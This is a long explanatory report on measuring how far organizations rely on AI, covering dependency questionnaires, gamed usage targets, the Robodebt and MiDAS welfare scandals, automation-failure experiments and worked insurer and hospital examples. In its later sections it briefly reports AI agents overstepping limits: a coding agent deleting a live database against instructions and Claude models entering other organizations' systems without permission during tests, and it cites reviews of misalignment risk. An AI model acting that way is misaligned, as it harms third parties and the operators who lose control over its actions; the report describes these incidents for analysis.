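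Psychologists have published much more evidence about their scales, which measure individuals. The LLM-D12 asks people how far they agree with 12 statements about the language model they use most. Half concern instrumental dependency, such as feeling uneasy about making decisions without the model, and the other half relationship dependency, such as treating it as a companion. *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model* (Coşkun Aslan, Uncular and colleagues, 2026) reports giving a Turkish translation to 387 people, most of them students, and dropping one statement that fitted poorly with the rest.

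The remaining answers were consistent with each other (Cronbach's alpha, which measures this consistency, was 0.87 out of a maximum of 1). When 55 of the participants answered again a week later, their two scores had a correlation of 0.70, so the first score accounted for only about half of the variation in the second, although a person's dependence is unlikely to change much in a week. The score is reliable enough for comparing large groups but poor for judging one employee.

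Tran, El-Haj and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency*, found similar consistency (0.89) among 386 people in Spain, all of whom used a model almost daily or felt that they depended on it. Both teams compared the scores with other questionnaires, including ones on internet addiction and trust in the model. Neither team had a colleague rate the same person or tested whether people with high scores made more mistakes or coped worse without AI.

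Tran and colleagues describe five other scales, based largely on addiction research, with questions about things like preoccupation and withdrawal. Tran and colleagues object that people who use a model heavily to work faster may score about the same as people who use it out of loneliness. One of the five, the Generative AI Dependency Scale, divides dependency into preoccupation, negative consequences and withdrawal. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of such measures, reports that this structure held across six studies with 1,333 people. Alkan, Boduroğlu and Yıgıter (2026), in *Adaptation and validation of the generative AI dependency scale*, found the same structure among 640 people in Turkey. This stability is useful, but it doesn't show how people with high scores would work without AI.

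An employer could try a shorter, four-statement scale from *From AI adaptation to innovation*. It includes statements such as "I depend on the AI system for the completion of my work" and has a consistency of 0.85. But averaging the answers across a department would be a bad measure of the organization, because the average would not show whether enough people can work unaided to keep the service going. The questionnaire would also miss a fully automated claims operation, which is perhaps the most dependent kind but has no users to fill it in.

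People are also poor judges of their own reliance. In *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025), students rated their own over-reliance after a task. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.36 with their measured over-reliance, and accounted for about 13% of the variation in it. Questionnaires they answered before the task, about their trust in AI and knowledge of it, had no significant correlation with over-reliance. The Finnish accountants hadn't noticed their skills eroding either.

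Checklists assess the organization's practices instead. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) presents a training framework with 119 measures for putting ethical requirements into practice. Eight of them fall under a requirement to limit over-reliance and deskilling. These include defining when staff should question AI output, ensuring that the system does not penalize users for rejecting its suggestions, and periodically reassessing how much people rely on it. An accompanying checklist includes a question about whether safeguards exist against the loss of human expertise.

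None of the eight measures requires quantifying anything. An insurer could adopt them all and still let AI settle 90% of its claims with nobody able to take over. Prégent and Grinbaum themselves describe the portfolio as an aid to thinking and warn against a tick-box approach.

They tried the framework in eleven training sessions with about 430 participants but did not measure what people learned, how closely different users agreed, or whether organizations that follow the measures suffer less harm. Their informal observations suggest that agreement would be low. People with legal backgrounds quickly focused on privacy and discrimination, while many AI researchers and engineers began with technical robustness. These differences are useful for discussion in training but would be a serious problem when combining the measures into a score.

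### When the measure becomes a target

Even a well-tested score may stop working once people have a reason to raise or lower it. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (Roytburg, 2026, *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*). AI usage targets have produced some unusually clear examples.

The best evidence comes from *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a study of a Chinese medical-device company identified only by a pseudonym. In March 2025 the company gave its roughly 5,000 non-production staff an AI assistant, and after a month only 14.8% had tried it. Managers then required everyone to submit at least 200 queries a month. Staff got a warning the first time they missed the target and faced a fine of about 2% of monthly pay if they kept missing it.

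By the end of June, 59.1% of staff had used the assistant, so the target did get people to try it. But 12% of active users submitted exactly 200 queries in a month, and 95% submitted no more than 220. Use surged in the last working days of each month. The researchers, who could read every query, classed 31% as repeated or unrelated to work. The true share of padding was probably higher, because they counted a query as repeated only if it exactly matched an earlier one, which would miss reworded repeats.

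In July the company lowered the target to 100 because staff had complained about the burden. Some branches switched at once, others later, and 15 were still enforcing the old target in December. Comparing the branches, Gong and colleagues estimate that the lower target cut use by about 29 queries per person per month, or 30%. About 26 of those 29 were repeated or off-task. Other queries fell by fewer than three a month, a change that was not statistically significant. An index built on query counts would have shown a large drop in reliance even though hardly any real use had disappeared.

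Monthly sales also rose by 7% among the sales staff, the only employees whose individual results the researchers could see. The researchers can't tell whether the staff sold more by wasting less time or by using the AI better, and the sales figures cover only eight branches.

American technology companies have had similar trouble. At Meta, an employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics" that ranked about 85,000 workers by the number of tokens they used. Roytburg reports that they used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million each on average. At Amazon, some staff set AI agents to work on unnecessary tasks to climb a ranking called Kirorank, according to Human Resources Director's *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (2026). Both rankings are now gone. Amazon said its ranking had never been an official tool, and it had told staff that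 token use would not affect their performance reviews. Some still worried that managers were watching, so a measure can evidently become a target even when the company hasn't set it as one.

Amazon still uses such figures. In an October memo to its software engineers, it called measures such as token use "deeply flawed" but said that they had correlated well with the results that matter. It also wants more than 80% of its developers to use AI each week. The memo advises managers to look at the teams that use AI least, to find out why, and at those that use it most, to check that they are delivering more. Human Resources Director reports that engineers who find AI unhelpful should document the reasons, and that the company treats this as useful information rather than a failure. People have less reason to inflate a number if managers use it to decide where to ask questions than if managers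 use it to rank them.

These employers all rewarded use. A regulator or an insurer would be more likely to penalize reliance, and the measures would then understate reliance instead of overstating it. If the medical-device company had fined people for exceeding 100 queries, some would have moved the rest to personal accounts. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) provides tentative evidence of this. In interviews, the students described uncritical dependence on AI only as something they used to do, and the paper warns that self-reports may understate behaviour people see as shameful. Employers deciding whether New York's Local Law 144 covers their hiring tools have a similar incentive to play down their reliance.

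Combining measures makes the score easier to game, because a firm can work on whichever measure takes the least effort to change. Suppose firm B has an employee click "approve" on most of the claims that its AI settles, and so reports a decision share of 0.1 instead of 0.4 while remaining just as dependent on AI. Its equally weighted average falls from 0.57 to 0.47, and its product falls by three quarters, from 0.17 to 0.04.

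Results from an unannounced switch-off are much harder to fake, since the easiest way to do well is to employ enough people who can do the work. Tests with planted errors have the same advantage. Both cost more than a questionnaire, but a regulator that relies on cheaper measures should expect those measures to become less reliable as the stakes rise.

### What large companies disclose

An outsider will find very little in companies' public documents to base a score on. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, searched 539 documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for any acknowledgement of 24 risks from AI. The companies were the 100 largest and a random sample of the next 900. Language models did the first round of coding, and people reviewed the results.

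Only 6% of the 100 largest companies acknowledged over-reliance and unsafe use as a risk, while 41% acknowledged discrimination. Among the 1,000 largest, an estimated 1.5% acknowledged over-reliance and unsafe use, with a confidence interval from 0.6% to 5.5%. The share was higher, at 13%, in sectors that experts had judged extremely vulnerable to over-reliance. Among the top 100, 4% acknowledged loss of human agency, which includes handing key decisions to AI.

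Even these figures may make the companies look better than they are. The over-reliance category includes people who become emotionally attached to chatbots, so a company could be counted in it for mentioning its customers' feelings without considering whether its own staff can still do their jobs. None of the 24 categories is specifically about a business that can't operate without its AI. On the other hand, Saeri and colleagues point out that a company may manage a risk without disclosing it, or disclose one without doing anything about it. They collected most of the documents in early 2026, and companies may have published more since.

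They recommend that companies report on a standard set of risks, with additions for their sector and their role in AI. Goodhart's law is a reason for caution, but mandatory reporting can also change what companies do. Saeri and colleagues cite research on British listed companies, which cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after the government made them report emissions. Reliance is harder to define than emissions, so if a rule required only "decision share", each company could choose the unit that made its figure look best.

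### One number or a short profile

The alternative to a single score is a short profile that leaves the measures apart. For a claims department it might contain:

- the decision share for each type of decision
- the share of planted errors that staff catch
- the share of staff who have recently handled a difficult case alone and got it right
- fallback capacity over a stated number of days, next to the impact tolerance

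*Beyond AI Literacy* similarly argues that researchers studying individuals should keep reliance, trust and dependency separate. Shelby also separates criticality from substitutability. Separate measures can reveal problems that a single measure would hide. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people who rely heavily on a model but rarely check its sources may be over-relying on it, even if the usual measures look fine. However, a profile leaves readers to decide how much weight to give each measure, and a manager can always cite whichever of the four numbers looks best.

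A company's board is better off with the profile. A rise in the combined score from 0.50 to 0.57 doesn't tell directors whether to hire assessors, retrain the ones they have or find a second supplier. The profile's four figures are few enough to read, and each points to a different remedy. The board can also set a limit for each one in advance, which makes it harder for managers to offset a failed continuity drill with good results elsewhere.

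A regulator with 300 firms and a few inspectors needs to decide which firms to inspect first. It could collect the profiles, rank the firms under several rules and start with those that rank near the top every time. Firms A and B change places depending on the rule, so the regulator would have to decide what it is looking for. It might test a sample of settled claims at firm A and run a switch-off at firm B. A single published score would be simpler, but every firm could then work out which reading was easiest to improve.

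An insurer that covers other companies against AI failures needs a single number to set a premium. That number should be the expected loss in money, with weights based on past claims, and it would differ between policies. For lost business during an outage, it depends mostly on fallback shortfall and how long outages last. For wrongful decisions, it depends on decision share, the AI's error rate and how many errors staff catch. Firm B should pay more than firm A for outage cover but, with the error and catch rates assumed earlier, less for cover against wrongful decisions.

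## Harm from weak systems that were heavily relied on

Some of the best-documented harm from automated decisions came from programs with almost no capability by modern standards. Public agencies in Australia and Michigan let simple software decide that people on benefits owed money, and later inquiries, reviews and court cases established how often the software was wrong.

### Australia's Robodebt scheme

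From July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's government ran an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover what it thought were welfare overpayments. The Department of Human Services compared the earnings people had declared with what their employers had told the tax office. Benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office often had only a yearly total. The software treated that total as if the person had earned the same amount every fortnight.

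Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in six months of work, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other six, correctly declaring no earnings. The software spreads the income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each, so the person seems to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when they were out of work. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the software calculates an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in total, even though the person owes nothing.

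Peter Whiteford of the Australian National University, who analysed the department's data for the later inquiry, explains in Austaxpolicy that people without standard full-time hours are unlikely to have steady earnings. Students are especially unlikely to have them, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. According to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, Whiteford warned about the error in 2017.

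Before Robodebt, staff looked into each mismatch individually, could ask employers for pay records, and did about 20,000 reviews a year. By late 2016 the automated scheme was starting about 20,000 a week. A letter asked the person to confirm or correct the figures online, some dating back to 2010. If they didn't reply, or no longer had their payslips, the averaged figure could be used to calculate a debt without any employee checking it.

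Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts was raised against more than 400,000 people. When the Federal Court approved a class action settlement in 2021, it put the number of people at about 433,000 and found that the government had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that income averaging as the department used it was inaccurate and unlawful. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, calling Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

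Some people appealed their debts and won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that numerous tribunal decisions rejected income averaging while the scheme continued. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and the department did not appeal its losses to the next level, where rulings would have been public. A successful appeal therefore helped the person who brought it but did not change the rule for anyone else. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's prudential regulator, APRA, reports that the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. The government did not stop raising debts based solely on averaged income until November 2019.

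The government refunded the money it had collected and paid A$112 million in compensation under the first settlement. In 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million. SBS News reports that the commission had advised against a separate compensation scheme because it would be too complex, and recommended higher welfare payments instead. The commission's 57 recommendations included a body with the power to monitor automated decisions, according to The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme*.

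Nobody has published a decision share for Robodebt as a whole. The share was close to 100% for people who couldn't supply pay records, because the averaged figure determined their debt. It was lower for people who could, because their records replaced the average.

The rule produced false debts, and automation applied it to far more people than staff could have reviewed. At the old pace of 20,000 reviews a year, staff would have reached fewer than 90,000 people over the life of the scheme. Even if every review had ended in a false debt, roughly four in five of the 433,000 people affected would have been spared had the department kept investigating cases by hand. But an equally automated scheme that used real fortnightly pay would also have spared nearly all of them. The two causes multiplied each other's effects, so it makes no sense to attribute, say, 60% of the harm to the rule and 40%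 to reliance.

### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. Bridge Michigan says it was designed to find fraud and operate without human oversight. The agency cut about a third of its staff, some 400 people, around that time.

MiDAS looked for mismatches between what claimants and employers had reported. Like Robodebt, it could spread earnings evenly over a period, in its case a quarter, and so treat claimants as having hidden income in weeks when they had truthfully reported none. It sent the claimant an online questionnaire, and a missing reply or an unfavourable answer could lead to an automatic finding of fraud, even though fraud requires intent and a mismatch between two records cannot establish it. The penalty could be up to four times the disputed benefit.

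Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the system had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, and that a review of some of them found it wrong 93% of the time. The Associated Press (2017) noted that the 93% figure, which is the one people usually quote, covers cases that the computer had decided.

In May 2017 the agency was reviewing about 28,000 more cases. It had reversed 47.5% of those reviewed so far that year, according to its statement *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). By August it had finished, and the final figures separate the computer's own findings from those in which an employee had taken part:

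| Fraud finding made by | Findings | Reversed on review |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer and an employee | 22,589 | 44% |

The computer alone made 64% of the findings. That is a minimum for the decision share, because employees may have deferred to the computer in some of the others. (It also leaves out the claims MiDAS passed without flagging them.)

If the automatic findings had been wrong only 44% of the time, about 16,500 fewer people would have faced a false one, nearly half of the roughly 34,000 who did. This is a rough estimate of what human involvement could have prevented, because the agency did not assign cases at random. For instance, claimants who never answered the questionnaire may have been more likely to get an automatic finding. An error rate of 44% is still terrible. Employees who start from a faulty accusation evidently don't correct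 it reliably, which fits the research on automation bias.

Claimants had 30 days to appeal, but the agency sent many notices to old addresses or to online accounts that people had stopped checking. Some learned of the accusation only when the state took their wages or tax refund.

The agency said in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) that it was refunding more than $20.8 million. The state had agreed to broad reforms that year after a lawsuit. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that claimants could sue the agency for damages over violations of their constitutional rights, and the state settled a class action for $20 million. The state also awarded Deloitte a $78 million contract to replace MiDAS, according to Bridge Michigan.

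Both cases show that a system with limited capability can still do serious harm. Accuracy still mattered, since averaging made both systems badly wrong about the people they assessed. But the software did the arithmetic correctly, and a far more capable model told to apply the same rule would have produced the same debts. It might have flagged a problem with the rule, but that would have helped only if somebody had read the warning.

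### Systems that leave no inquiry

Governments set up inquiries after disasters, so the official record is a very biased sample of automated systems. Suppose 100 agencies rely heavily on software to settle debts, and two of them cause a scandal. The inquiry reports will cover only those two, so someone who read nothing else would conclude that heavy reliance always ends badly, when in this example it did so 2% of the time.

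Faulty systems that hardly anyone relied on are missing too. If a benefits office had tried averaging and its staff had thrown away the results after a week, there would have been nothing to investigate. A researcher needs both missing groups to compare the risk of heavy and light reliance.

Pilots rely heavily on autopilot, which has a good record. According to *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, flying by hand required continuous attention, which made fatigue a safety threat on long flights, and automation improved safety and flight performance. The paper also warns that automation can make pilots complacent.

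An autopilot has a far higher decision share over a long flight than MiDAS had over fraud findings. But manufacturers must have it certified before use, and a trained pilot is present and can switch it off. Investigators also study near misses, so airlines learn about many faults before they kill anyone. The comparison shows that decision share alone is a poor guide to harm, but it can't show which of these differences matters most.

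### More help, harder falls

Experiments avoid the selection problem because researchers decide how much to automate and can make the system fail for every participant. The best-known summary is a 2014 meta-analysis in which Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments on tasks such as air traffic control and running industrial processes.

They ranked systems by degree of automation, which depends on how much a system does at each of four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a claims department, software would fetch the policy and the repair bill at the first stage, estimate the loss at the second, recommend a payment at the third and send the money at the fourth.

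For each experiment, the researchers calculated the correlation between the ranking by automation and the ranking by performance. A correlation of +1 means that more automation always went with better performance, and −1 means that it always went with worse performance.

| | All experiments | Experiments that crossed from information to action |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the system worked | +0.51 | +0.68 |
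| Performance after it failed | −0.34 | −0.90 |

With more automation, routine performance improved, but people did worse when the automation broke down and they had to take over. Wickens named this the lumberjack effect, because the higher the tree, the harder it falls. The trade-off was sharpest when researchers compared systems that only supplied information with systems that chose the action. The proposed explanation is that people who choose the action themselves keep track of the situation, so they are better prepared to take over.

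The −0.90 correlation is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Six experiments crossed the boundary from information to action, but only two seem to have measured performance after a breakdown. Even the −0.34 correlation comes from just nine experiments. Because the original papers rarely reported effect sizes, the researchers worked from rankings, so the correlations show how consistently performance fell, not how far. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments.

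The effect also does not imply that more automation does more harm overall. Suppose fuller automation prevents 10 errors a day at an insurer but adds 500 each time the system fails. The insurer makes fewer errors as long as failures are more than 50 days apart.

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) tests the boundary more cleanly. The researchers had 204 students manage simulated air traffic. For half, the software highlighted aircraft that might come too close to each other, and the student decided whether to act. For the other half, the software moved the aircraft apart by itself. Both versions missed the same six of 30 conflicts.

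Students with the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it had missed, but they resolved about as many. A 12-second delay could be fatal in air traffic control but would make no difference to an insurance claim. The lumberjack effect would therefore matter to an office if it made people miss errors entirely, and the experiment found no significant difference in how many conflicts students resolved.

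### Nuclear operators and the dispute

Professionals may cope better than students. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. The crews followed operating procedures with different amounts of computer support. More automation did not significantly worsen their handling of failures or change their workload, and it improved their awareness of the situation, which the lumberjack effect predicts would decline.

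The same researchers had already collected other results of this kind in a 2018 talk, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*. In an earlier nuclear experiment, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on performance after a failure. The researchers conceded that most participants were engineers, not licensed operators, and worked alone instead of in crews. They also found no decline in performance after failures in the comparable studies from other fields that had measured it.

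In their reply, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues raised five objections. The most important is that the automation, which was software that guided the crews, never failed. The fault was a valve in the plant that did not close. Better guidance could well help a crew deal with a stuck valve, but that doesn't show how they would manage if the guidance disappeared or was wrong.

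They also objected that the study measured awareness by asking operators which readings were important, not what the readings were. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The study didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't test both halves of the trade-off. With only eight crews in each condition, it could also have missed a real decline. The operators' own ratings did support the lumberjack effect, since operators reported more trouble staying in control as automation increased.

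Given these objections, the experiment can't refute the lumberjack effect. But Wickens and colleagues accept that it is still an open question whether the effect holds among professionals.

Skraaning and Jamieson responded in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) that researchers often define automation failure too narrowly, citing three aviation safety events. An autopilot can work as its designers intended and still endanger a flight because a sensor gives it a false reading. Their point also applies to the welfare cases. Robodebt and MiDAS both ran as specified, so staff never faced the kind of sudden breakdown that occurs in laboratory systems.

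### From control rooms to language models

In *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2026) point out that generative AI automates all four stages at once. For example, a chatbot asked to settle a claim can find the relevant clause, interpret it, recommend a payment and write the letter. They argue that researchers established the classic effects only among trained operators doing narrowly defined tasks, whereas nearly a billion people now use generative AI without training for almost anything. They say it is an open question whether the effects persist in these conditions. Most of the operators in the meta-analysis were students who had learned the task for the experiment, so "trained" overstates their preparation, but they still knew what the system was for and what a failure would look like.

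Language models also tend to fail differently from the automation in most of the older experiments, which stopped or missed something that people could see on the screen. A language model usually produces an answer whether or not it is right, so its user has to detect the failure before taking over. The correlations from 2014 therefore can't predict how much worse people will do when a chatbot errs. The boundary between information and action is more likely to apply to language models, because it concerns what the person still has to do rather than how the software works.

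Agents routinely cross that boundary. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people using language-model agents for six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying credit card bills. The agent first wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step, and the researchers varied how much people took part in each phase.

Taking part helped people correct imperfect plans and fix errors in execution, which improved the results. But it also took more mental effort and made people less confident in their decisions, and in some tasks their changes made the plan worse. It didn't help them learn when to trust the agent, possibly because its wrong plans looked plausible. These findings support keeping people involved in choosing actions, though not in every task. Testing the lumberjack effect would require making the agent fail after people had got used to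 it, which this study didn't do.

A smaller experiment, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), examined how 36 people oversaw AI agents. Participants ran tests and inspected the output, but didn't run the check that would have revealed a hidden defect, and sometimes misread the results they had. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. Visible failures could prompt them to look harder, but the effect did not always last. A company that logs how often staff open and test an agent's work could therefore record many checks even when staff are missing defects.

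*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument about fading skills to the people who oversee agents. It describes users who approve so many requests that they stop reading them, and experienced developers who assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. It is a position paper that draws on other people's studies, and it did not measure how oversight changes over months of use.

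Michigan's employees could at least reopen their claim files, and the state could refund what it had taken. Some agents' actions are harder to reverse. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classifies reported incidents, including one from July 2025 in which a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a company's live database despite an instruction to change nothing. The founder found out afterwards. If the same model had only been able to suggest the deletion, the founder could have refused.

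## Whether reliance tracks harm better than capability

Robodebt and MiDAS did great harm with almost no capability. Cases like these suggest that a regulator should care more about how far an organization relies on its AI than about how capable the AI is. Step by step, the argument is:

1. A model's errors do harm through what people do with its output.
2. For a given error rate, harm grows with the share of decisions the AI settles, the share of its errors that nobody catches and the share of the work that nobody could do without it.
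3. Organizations that use the same few models differ more in these respects than in the capability of their AI.
4. Auditors can measure these differences.

Reliance therefore predicts differences in harm between deployments better than capability does. "Reliance" here means everything in the second step, including oversight and fallback.

The conclusion is about comparisons between organizations, such as why one insurer harms more customers than another in the same year. It could be true even if better models made every deployment safer or more dangerous.

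### Victims who rely on nothing

The first step fails for misuse. If a criminal uses a model to find a security flaw in a hospital's software, the model has made no error, and the hospital may not use AI at all. The criminal relies on the model, but no auditor will measure that reliance. The harm depends on whether the model can find the flaw and how well the hospital has protected itself.

Something close to this happened in October 2026 with PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. Security researchers reported two critical flaws in it after audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). They were trying to get the flaws fixed, so this was not misuse. But word of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit them before they were repaired. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell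 postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. Five days after the fixes came out, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed* (2026).

A bakery with a PHP website and no AI would have scored zero on every measure of reliance on AI, yet its software had the same flaws as that of a bank that used AI everywhere. The dependence that mattered was on PHP, so a bakery that also took orders by telephone had less to lose.

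AI agents acting on their own can also harm people who never chose to use them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models got into other organizations' real systems without permission. The models were taking cybersecurity tests and had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the open internet.

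The owners of the systems that Claude entered had not relied on it for anything, so measuring their reliance would have given no warning. One could still defend the first step by saying that the testers relied on Claude, since they let its actions take effect without checking each one. That is a fair use of the word, and it fits the coding agent that deleted a company's database. But measuring the testers' reliance would have given little warning, because a much weaker model with just as little supervision would have failed to get in.

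Assessments of catastrophic risk also use capability as evidence. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) begins its argument about misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) by claiming that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The report rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in the previous edition, as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes.

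In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), thought the risk rating of "low" was probably right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

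This kind of reassurance weakens as models improve, and they are improving quickly. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the length of task AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need, doubles about every 3.6 months. A measure of reliance could stay flat for a year while this kind of risk grew a lot.

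The risk of harm depends partly on how an organization uses a model. Anthropic considers its customers' use of its models less likely to cause catastrophic harm than its own internal use, even though some of the models are the same. But reliance alone isn't enough to assess this risk.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues for analysing autonomous misalignment, deliberate misuse, organizational failure and competitive deployment separately, because they may have different causes and safeguards. The paper rejects the simple rule that more capable AI means greater danger. People can do severe harm with a system that has little autonomy, and an organization's failures may depend more on its decisions about deployment than on the AI's capability.

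The argument for reliance is therefore best limited to organizations that use AI to make their own decisions and get some of those decisions wrong. It still covers the insurers, hospitals and benefits offices that most regulators deal with.

### A thousand claims at two insurers

Suppose two insurers each handle 1,000 claims. The heavy user's AI settles 90% of them and gets 1% of those wrong, and its staff catch a fifth of the errors. The light user has a worse model, which settles 20% of claims and gets 5% of those wrong, but its staff catch four fifths of the errors. The AI errors that reach customers are:

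heavy user: 900 × 1% × 4/5 = 7.2

light user: 200 × 5% × 1/5 = 2

The heavy user sends out more than three times as many AI mistakes as the light user, even though its model is wrong one-fifth as often. So far, reliance seems to track harm better than capability does.

But people settle the other claims, and they make mistakes too. A wrong refusal harms the claimant just as much when a person makes it. If staff get 3% wrong, they add 3 errors on the heavy user's 100 claims and 24 on the light user's 800. The totals are then 10.2 for the heavy user and 26 for the light user, so the ranking reverses.

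The second step of the argument is true as stated, because it concerns errors by the AI. The conclusion concerns harm, and a deployment also prevents harm when it replaces people who would have done worse. Swapping the models between the two insurers makes this clearer:

| Model's error rate | Wrong decisions, heavy user | Wrong decisions, light user |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.2 | 24.4 |
| 5% | 39 | 26 |

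The heavy user does much less harm than the light user with the better model, but more with the worse one. An auditor who knows only how much each insurer relies on AI therefore can't tell which one harms more customers. Knowing only the model's error rate isn't enough to tell how much harm either insurer does.

Handing one more claim to the AI reduces errors on average if

AI error rate × share of errors missed < human error rate

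The left side is 0.8% for the heavy user and 1% for the light user. Both are well below 3%, so both insurers would make fewer mistakes by relying on AI more. For the light user, this holds as long as its staff keep catching more than 40% of the AI's errors. They might not, since people tend to check AI output less carefully when they have more of it to check.

The result also depends on nobody checking the decisions people make. If a second employee reviewed those decisions and caught four fifths of the errors, the totals would be 7.8 for the heavy user and 6.8 for the light user, so the light user would again do slightly better.

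Reliance is a much better guide to what happens if the model gets worse. Each extra percentage point of model error adds 7.2 wrong decisions at the heavy user and 0.4 at the light user. If a faulty update makes each model wrong on another 3% of the claims it settles, the heavy user's total rises from 10.2 to 31.8 wrong decisions, while the light user's rises from 26 to 27.2. A regulator worried about a bad update should visit the heavy user first, even though it does less harm in an ordinary week.

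Outages work the same way. If each insurer handles 1,000 claims a day and has no spare staff, a day without AI leaves 900 claims unsettled at the heavy user and 200 at the light user. If a late decision counts as much as a wrong one, the heavy user loses its advantage when both systems are down for more than about one day in 44, or eight days a year.

### When the AI is better than the doctor

Figures for AI and human error on the same cases are hard to find, but Microsoft published some in a *Science* study in October 2026. Its system, MAI-DxO, has several AI agents act as a panel of doctors who question the patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could consult reference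 materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and the physicians 47%. A Korean news report (박, 2026, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*) adds that there were 304 hard cases and that physicians without references got 22% right.

Suppose a hospital had 1,000 cases like the hard ones and accepted the system's diagnosis unchecked in 900 of them. The system would get 153 of those wrong, and the hospital's generalists would get 64 of the other 100 wrong, for a total of 217. A hospital that accepted the system's diagnosis in only 200 cases and left the rest to its generalists would get 546 wrong. Under the comparative definition, the first hospital would not be over-relying on AI, at least on average, while the second would be relying on it too little.

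No hospital should act on that calculation yet. Hospitals normally send cases this hard to specialists or teams, which the study did not test. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) stresses that the study was a simulation and did not establish what would happen to patients. Counting wrong diagnoses also gives a missed cancer the same weight as a mislabelled rash. 박 reports that Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which should answer some of these questions.

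In the study, Microsoft tried the system with models from several developers, and OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 did best. Stronger underlying models accounted for much of the improvement, according to ifeng's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), and Microsoft's panel arrangement added to it. Whether heavy reliance is a good idea therefore depends on capability, since a hospital that had relied just as heavily on an earlier model might have made more wrong diagnoses than its doctors would have.

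### Do organizations differ more in reliance?

If all organizations used equally good models, capability might cause a great deal of harm and still be useless for predicting which organizations suffer more of it. Similarly, every house fire needs oxygen, but an insurer can't use oxygen to price fire cover because every house has it.

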